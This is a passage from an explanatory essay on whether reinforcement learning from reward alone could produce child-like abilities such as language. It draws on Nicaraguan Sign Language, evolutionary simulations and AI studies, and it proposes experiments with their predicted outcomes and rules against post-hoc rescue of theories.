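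These models also have no desires, so they never use words to get a biscuit or attention, as a child does. Reward has a natural role in learning to use language this way, and BabyLM has begun to explore it. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) mentions an "interaction" track in which a small model learns by talking with a larger one. *BabyBabelLM* describes a project that taught Italian to a small English model with rewards from an Italian "parent" model. The small model had already learned English by prediction, so it is closer to a schoolchild learning a second language than to an infant.

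### A language that children built

Before the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and used gestures they had worked out at home. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of deaf children together. The teachers concentrated on Spanish and lip-reading, without much success, while the children pooled their gestures in the playground and on the buses. Younger children who joined them in the 1980s developed these shared gestures into a fuller language, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language.

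In 2004, Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek studied one of the changes by asking people to describe a cartoon cat tumbling down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured while speaking showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, just as the two happen together in the event. The first group of signers used separate signs for "roll" and "descend" about a quarter of the time, and the later groups did so most of the time. Separate signs look less like the event, but people can recombine them to describe other events.

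No adult could have rewarded the children for using a grammar that didn't exist yet. The children may have rewarded each other by understanding, which would explain why they wanted shared signs but not why they split up a gesture that was already clear. Similarly, agents that invent signals for a reward can succeed with codes whose parts they can't reuse.

A more promising reply is that each new group of children has to learn the language from limited examples, and reusable parts are easier to learn. If so, artificial agents should invent more systematic codes when newcomers keep joining them. In 2019, Fushan Li and Michael Bowling found that the agents' code became more structured when the researchers regularly replaced the listening agent with an untrained one. The agents still got a reward for communicating, but the structure came from having to teach beginners. Their code described only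 simple objects, so the experiment reproduced only a small part of what the Nicaraguan children did.

### Evolution as an outer training loop

The reply that covers every case is that evolution did the training, with reproductive success as the reward. This view has two loops. In the outer loop, genes that help their carriers leave more descendants become more common. In the inner loop, a child's brain learns during her life, using whatever learning signals and starting structure those genes provide.

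A 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan shows how the two loops can help each other. Each creature has 20 connections, and only one combination of settings helps it. Guessing that combination would take about a million tries, and a creature with 19 right settings does no better than one with none. But genes can also leave a connection open, so that the creature tries different settings during its life. If half the genes are open, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong, a creature has a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, chance of having no wrong genes. About three of the first thousand creatures could therefore learn the answer. Those that learn it sooner leave more offspring, so the right genes spread. Many connections stay open even after the wrong genes have almost disappeared, because the creatures can learn those settings quickly enough.

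Evolution could have made almost any ability common to a species innate, so it can be used to explain any awkward finding. The explanation is testable only if someone specifies what should be innate and what shouldn't. Knowledge should tend to be innate if it stays true for thousands of generations and an animal needs it before it has time to learn. A chick that walks on its first day needs to know about hidden objects sooner than a baby who is carried everywhere. Vocabulary changes too fast to be innate.

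Aw and colleagues use this argument to reconcile innate structure with Sutton's "bitter lesson", his view that general methods with plenty of computation eventually beat knowledge built in by hand. They argue that if evolution found the structure by search, it came from the kind of general method Sutton favours. That seems a fair defence of search, but it gives much less support to the claim about humans. The outer loop can use something like reward to produce an inner learner that mostly learns without it, just as DiscoRL's search for high scores produced agents that predict things nobody specified. If evolution gave babies learning signals that respond to unexpected syllables and moving objects, then children are not trained only by reward, even if reward drove the evolutionary search.

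## Experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart

Researchers can retrain an artificial network with prediction switched off, which they can't do with a child. Five experiments of this kind would separate the rival hypotheses better than the existing evidence does. Small versions of most of them exist, but the full versions are still proposals.

### Varying the learning signal

The most direct experiment trains copies of one network in the same simulated world and changes only what they learn from. One copy learns from reward alone, one from predicting its next observations, and one from both. Each gets as much experience as a five-year-old. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has, over five years,

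12 × 365 × 5 = 21,900 hours

of waking experience. At ten decisions a second, that comes to

21,900 × 3,600 × 10 = 788,400,000 decisions.

This budget is small for the field but may still be enough. AdA and its teacher played for about 525 years in total, 210 times as long. DreamerV3 found Minecraft diamonds within about 1,390 hours, 6% of the budget. The networks may replay stored experience any number of times, since brains seem to replay events too, but the researchers should report how much computation this takes.

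Giving the copies the same experience is harder, because what an agent sees depends on what it does. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens by a carousel, so that one kitten walked around while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. The passengers later did badly on tests of visually guided movement. Researchers could separate the effect of the learning signal from the effect of choosing where to look by recording what each of the three agents experienced, then training new copies of all three kinds on every recording. If every kind learns best from the reward-trained agent's recording, much of the benefit of reward came from collecting good data.

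The prediction-only copy also needs a way to act. The simplest solution is to freeze each copy after training and add a small output layer, which learns to choose actions from reward during a further 219 hours (1% of the budget). Another option is the method in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), in which agents explore and learn to reach goals without a reward function or demonstrations. Some methods are harder to classify. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) rewards an agent for finding things that its own model predicts badly. This reward is computed from prediction, so the method should count as using both signals.

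Two more copies serve as controls. One receives randomly shuffled rewards, because some language models improved even when their rewards were random. The other has built-in detectors for objects, number and other people, as Elizabeth Spelke's view of infants would suggest. Each copy takes 40 tests that most five-year-olds pass in the same simulator, such as finding a toy that has rolled behind a sofa. Its score is the number of tests it passes.

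Researchers have already compared reward alone with reward plus prediction. In the foraging experiment by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, predicting position helped only in large arenas, so a test in a small world could easily miss the benefit of prediction. Nobody seems to have made the full comparison using only as much experience as a child gets.

The experiment could mislead if the method chosen for one signal is poor. *StarWM* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Rakelly and colleagues, which found that none of three common ways to learn without reward is reliable for control by itself. One of them can represent two situations that call for different actions as the same. If one prediction method fails, that doesn't show that prediction fails in general, and the same is true of reward. The experiment should therefore run each copy with several algorithms.

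### How far the results should change beliefs

Suppose someone starts with the beliefs in the second column below. The other columns give the probability of each result if that view is true. All the numbers are invented.

| View | Belief before | Reward-only copy does well | Prediction-only copy does well | Only the copy with both does well | Only the copy with built-in detectors does well | No copy does well |
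|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone is enough | 10% | 50% | 5% | 15% | 2% | 28% |
| Prediction does nearly everything | 20% | 2% | 50% | 18% | 2% | 28% |
| Both signals are needed | 40% | 3% | 12% | 55% | 3% | 27% |
| Innate structure is needed | 30% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 45% | 40% |

If the reward-only copy does well, Bayes' rule multiplies each starting belief by the probability in that column. This gives 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 for the reward view and 0.072 for all four views together, so belief in the reward view rises from 10% to 0.05/0.072, or 69%. The other results change the beliefs as follows:

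| Result | Reward alone | Prediction | Both | Innate structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-only copy does well | 69% | 6% | 17% | 8% |
| Prediction-only copy does well | 3% | 62% | 30% | 6% |
| Only the copy with both does well | 5% | 12% | 73% | 10% |
| Only the copy with built-in detectors does well | 1% | 3% | 8% | 88% |
| No copy does well | 9% | 18% | 35% | 38% |

If every copy failed, the probability of the reward view would fall only from 10% to 9%, because under every view the copies could fail for dull reasons, such as a simulator with too little in it. These numbers give that result a 31% chance, so it would be worth running small pilots to make sure that at least one copy can learn. The probability of the reward view would fall much further if the copy trained on reward alone failed and another copy succeeded with the same experience.

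### Varying the architecture

Dulberg and colleagues found that four modules met four bodily needs better than one network did, but the two agents also had different rewards. An experiment with four agents would separate the effect of the modules from the effect of the rewards. Two agents would have a single network, and two would have four separate networks. Within each pair, one agent would learn from a combined reward and the other from a separate reward for each need. The single network with separate rewards would have four outputs, one per need, that share most of their weights. The combined reward should be the plain sum of the separate ones, so that an extreme shortage of water doesn't wipe out the reward for food.

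Matching the agents takes more than giving them the same number of weights. In the original study, each hidden layer had 1,024 units in the single network and 500 in each module. The number of weights between two layers grows with the square of their width, so the totals are similar (1,024² is about 1.05 million, and 4 × 500² is 1 million), but the four modules together have nearly twice as many units. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that they could remove about 90% of the weights from a 512-unit network with little effect, whereas a 64-unit network did much worse. Researchers should therefore run at least two versions of the comparison, one matching weights and another matching computation.

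Experimenters should also tune each design separately, trying the same number of settings for each. Dulberg and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the single network, then used it for the modules too. With that discount, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value, so both designs would probably need a higher discount factor in a larger world.

The most informative measure is how the gap between the modular agent and the single-network agent changes as both get larger. Suppose the modular agent leads by 20 points when each agent has 1 million weights. If its lead falls to 10 points at 4 million, 5 at 16 million and 2.5 at 64 million, the lead is shrinking towards zero, and the single network was just too small. If the lead instead falls from 20 to 14, 11 and 9.5, it is levelling off at about 8, and a larger network won't remove it. Repeating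 the test with two, four, eight and sixteen needs would show whether the lead grows when the agents have more needs to balance.

A gap can also close because the task is so easy that all the agents score near the maximum, so the task needs to be hard enough that even the largest agents sometimes fail. If the single network catches up by developing specialised groups of units, that supports the hypothesis, because nobody designed those groups.

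### Predicting people without fitting to them

Eckstein and colleagues fitted classic models and a general recurrent network to human choices in the game with four drifting options. The best classic model scored 60.6% at predicting people's choices, and the network scored 68.3%. A better test of whether reinforcement learning produces human-like behaviour would be to train a network only on reward, without any human choices, and measure how well it predicts what people choose.

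The network would first play millions of such games for points. In the original game, the average payment μ of each option changes on every turn by the rule

μ ← 0.9836μ + 0.0164 × 50 + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8. Each payment then varies around that average with a standard deviation of 4. After training, the researchers freeze the weights, show the network what a person has chosen and won so far, and record the probability it gives to that person's next choice.

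The two scores are geometric averages of these probabilities, so confident mistakes lower them sharply. If a model gives four choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, its score is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4), or 52%, although it favoured the right option three times out of four.

This is one reason optimal play is the wrong target. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks that were almost indistinguishable from ideal players, and a network in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) earned more than Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method. People don't play like that. In *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026), people who repeatedly chose airlines carried over some of what they had learned from one route to the next, but less than an ideal learner would. A perfect player would often be nearly certain of a choice that a person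 didn't make, so it would score badly at predicting people's choices.

Researchers should therefore be allowed to fit a few numbers to the 690 people in the original training group, half as many as the classic model has. One sets how random the choices are, another limits the network's memory, and a third might allow for occasional slips. The same values apply to everyone, the weights stay fixed, and the researchers score the network on the 86 test people once. They shouldn't add a bonus for repeating the last choice, since repetition is part of what the network is supposed to explain.

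The choice of training games gives a researcher much more freedom, because they could keep changing the games until the network happened to resemble people. It would be better to choose two sets of games in advance, one containing only the drifting game and the other also containing many situations in which rising payments tend to keep rising. If people prefer rising payments because they have spent their lives in a world with trends, only the network trained on the wider set should show that preference.

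Similar experiments exist for simpler games. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a network trained on 20,000 two-armed bandits and then played 300 new ones with its weights frozen. When the researchers stopped telling it what it had won, it did no better than chance. The closest precedent, *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Binz and Schulz, 2022), compared reward-trained networks with 44 people on short two-armed bandits. Networks with tight limits on description length chose rather noisily according to average rewards, while those with looser limits also took account of uncertainty. The networks gave the best description of 32 of the 44 people. Nobody appears to have tested such a network against the 60.6% and 68.3% marks.

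A score of 65% would close 57% of the gap between the two marks, which would be impressive for a network that had never seen a person play. But the score alone wouldn't show that the network chooses for the same reasons as people. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) tested this with simulated players whose rule for choosing was known. In one version, the players responded only to rewards. A language model trained on their choices and rewards gave their next choice an average probability of about 68%, and one trained on the choices alone gave it 62%, because past choices reveal a lot about past rewards. Xie then replaced each player's rewards with another player's. The true rule's score fell from 70% to 9%, as it should, but the score of the model trained on both choices and rewards fell only from 68% to 56%. That model therefore predicted the players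 well while depending on rewards much less than they did.

Researchers should therefore compare the network's score with that of a model that sees only past choices. They should also have the network play by itself, to see whether it reproduces human patterns without human choices to follow. One such pattern is that people tried all four options in four consecutive turns about twice as often as the flexible version of the classic model did. An even better test would change what people experience. The experimenter could give half the players an unexpected payment of 90 on turn 40, then see whether their choices shift as the network predicts.

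### Behaviour that nobody rewarded

Another experiment tests whether agents learn four kinds of behaviour that training never rewarded. Researchers train the agents in a varied world, reward them for meeting bodily needs, then freeze their weights and test them in new places. People take the same tests in the same simulator. The software described by Carvalho and colleagues already allows this for simpler worlds and records response times.

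A version of Tolman's maze experiment would test latent learning. An agent visits a maze ten times without finding food, then finds some at the far end. The experimenter counts the wrong turns it makes on its next visit and compares them with those of an agent that found food every time and one that is new to the maze. Before the test, half of the agents should be trained in worlds where useful places keep changing, and half in worlds where they never move. If latent learning comes from reward, it should be much stronger in the agents trained in changing worlds.

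The test of devalued outcomes also comes from research on rats. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then gave them the pellets with an injection that made them ill. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, they pressed it less than rats whose pellets had not been paired with illness. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing. A human-like or rat-like agent should therefore work less for devalued food early in training, but adjust less after long practice. The test must devalue the food in a way the agent has never met, because agents trained with a reward like ForageWorld's already learn that food is worth less when they are full.

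In the test for needless imitation, an expert taps a transparent box twice and then opens it to get a prize. Researchers would measure how often agents copy the taps, minus how often they tap without a demonstration. If children copy useless steps because adults' actions often have hidden purposes, agents trained in a world with many hidden causes should copy more than agents that can always see how things work. If no agent copies until the researchers add a reward for approval, that would favour the hypothesis that children copy because of an innate social drive.

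The test of new goals has an easy part and a hard part. In the easy part, researchers ask for an object that the agent has often passed but never had a reason to fetch, as in the maze study by Carvalho and colleagues. In the hard part, they leave the agent alone for an hour with its needs met and nothing to do. Judges watch recordings of agents and of children using the same simulator and try to tell them apart, which would be easy if the agent stood still until it got hungry.

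Each of these tests has precedents, but no one seems to have run all four on the same agents. Reward scores can't replace the tests. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues restricted their foraging agents to a forward view, the agents' final performance did not reveal major differences in their behaviour. The four tests could still mislead if researchers report only their best agent. If a useless agent has an independent 50% chance of passing each test, it passes all four with probability 1/16. Among 20 such agents, the chance that at least one passes all four is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or about 72%.

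### A population that starts without language

The most ambitious experiment would put a group of agents with no human data in a world where talking would help, and test whether they develop a language with grammar. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a small scale. In its game, a speaker sees several pictures and sends one symbol, and a listener has to pick the picture the speaker meant. Every agent plays both roles. Whole populations came to share the same symbols, and the more widely shared a code was, the easier it was to learn.

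This is good evidence that agents can agree on words without a central authority, but only the speaker learned from reward alone, earning 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The listener saw the correct answer after a mistake and also trained to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. For two of the four sets of pictures, the agents received the output of a vision network already trained on a large collection of photographs. Each message was also a single symbol, so it couldn't have grammar.

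In the proposed version, agents see only raw images, send sequences of up to 20 symbols, and earn reward for staying fed and safe, never for communication itself. They need to tell each other about things that happened out of sight. With 20 individuals and 20 actions, there are 20 × 20 × 19 = 7,600 possible events in which one individual does something to another. A code with a separate name for each event needs 7,600 names, while a language with grammar needs 40 words and a way to mark who did what to whom.

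Newcomers regularly replace older agents, and each gets only as much experience as a child does. A newcomer that hears about 1,000 different events would learn at most 13% of the names in the first kind of code, but could learn all of the second. The researchers keep some events out of the newcomer's training. If it has heard about Ana feeding Ben but never about Ben feeding Ana, it should still understand a message saying that Ben fed Ana. Good performance on such reversals would be fairly strong evidence of grammar. Longer messages, such as one about the agent that fed Ben yesterday, would test whether the grammar can build phrases inside phrases.

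Bigger networks may not help agents develop messages with reusable parts. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) cites a finding by Resnick and colleagues that agents with too much capacity memorise messages and never develop reusable parts, and that agents whose messages carry too little information can't develop them either. This is a problem for a hypothesis that relies on a large network, so the researchers should vary network size and test whether the arrival of newcomers makes up for excess capacity.

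*The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also offers some theoretical support, with mathematical models in which reinforcement produces grammar once some messages are more likely than others. But according to the paper, the learning rule also works as a rule for tracking how often forms occur, which is closer to prediction. A second population that learns to predict messages as well as to earn reward would help separate the effects of reinforcement and prediction.

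The designers could accidentally supply the grammar by describing each event to the agents as an actor, an action and a recipient. The agents would then only have to read out the three parts in order, which is why they should be given raw images instead. A success would be much more informative than a failure, because language is the part of human behaviour that reward has come least close to producing from scratch. A failure would be hard to interpret, since the agents might only need more time or more to talk about.

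### What each view predicts

The experiments are most useful if the rivals expect different results:

| Experiment | One network, reward alone | Mostly prediction | Innate structure | Several modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning signal | The reward-only copy catches up within a child's budget | The prediction-only copy nearly matches the copy with both | Only the copy with built-in detectors does well | All single networks fall short of an agent with separate parts |
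| Architecture | The modules' lead shrinks to zero with size | The lead mostly disappears when both designs also learn to predict | Modules help only if they match innate divisions | The lead persists and grows with the number of needs |
| Predicting people | The frozen network gets close to 68.3% | A network that first learned to predict a rich world scores higher | Scores stay low without human starting assumptions | Separate memories for rewards and actions raise the score |
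| Unrewarded behaviour | All four kinds appear after training in varied worlds | Latent learning appears without any reward training | Needless imitation requires a built-in social drive | The shift from flexible choice to habit requires a separate habit system |
| Population | Shared reward and newcomers produce grammar | Grammar appears only if agents also predict messages | Codes stay simple without built-in biases | Language requires a part with its own learning signal |

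Some of these cells are guesses about what a rival would predict, so supporters of each view should write down their own predictions, with probabilities, before anyone trains a network.

### Rules against rescuing a theory afterwards

The researchers should publish the reward, as code, before training starts. It must not list correct actions, and it must stay the same in every world. If they change it, they start a new experiment and must report the old one too, because a success is weak evidence if failed attempts go unreported. In the invented example, the reward-only copy had a 3% chance of doing well even if both signals were needed. A team that tried 20 different rewards, with an independent 3% chance each time, would have a 46% chance of at least one such success. One team should write the reward and another the tests, without showing them to each other.

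Researchers should also declare everything they built in, including the senses, the set of actions, the order of tasks and any extra learning signals. For example, *Baby Sophia* (2025) describes a simulated infant that learned to touch its own body and watch its hands, and credits "purely curiosity-based signals, with no external supervision". But the rewards encouraged the agent to touch all of its body and follow its hands with its gaze, and a curriculum moved it from one hand to two. These additions may be a reasonable model of what evolution gives a baby, but the result isn't evidence that a general curiosity would lead to the same behaviour. Wherever possible, researchers should remove each built-in item in turn and repeat the training.

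Human data can also leak in through pretrained vision networks, reward models that learned from text, and the simulator itself. Khurram Javed of Oak Lab told Sequoia Capital that engineers who build simulators for self-driving cars keep correcting them after seeing what goes wrong on real roads, so the simulators still depend on human expertise. Most of these experiments need a simulator, but researchers could test for more specific leaks by building a world in which ripe fruit is blue, poisonous fruit is red and a nod means no. If an agent reaches for the red fruit more often than chance on its first day, it has probably learned something from humans.

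### What the from-scratch companies would need to publish

Huang and Lin, who invested in Ineffable Intelligence, write that its kind of system could "rediscover and then transcend" human inventions, including language. The population experiment would test the claim about language. To support that claim, the company would need to publish its reward, a full list of what it built in, and the results of every training run, including failed ones. A saved copy of the network at 21,900 hours of experience would let others compare it with a child, even if the company trained it for much longer.

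It would also need to count experience that the final agent never had. Kahn reports that Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on DiscoRL, will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. If Ineffable uses a learning rule found by a similar search, the games played during that search should count toward the total. Oh and two of the other new cofounders also worked on AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II that began by imitating human games. If Ineffable did anything similar, it could not claim to have used no imitation.

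Testing Oak Lab's agents would raise different problems. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that future robots won't each start from scratch, because people will copy a trained one and let it carry on learning. A claim that a robot learned from scratch would then have to cover the training of every earlier robot it was copied from, back to random weights. Oak Lab's agents are also meant never to stop learning, so freezing them for a test would remove what Sutton and Javed consider essential. Outside testers would need two copies of the same agent, one frozen and one still learning, and a fresh pair for each test so that practice on one test doesn't help with the next.
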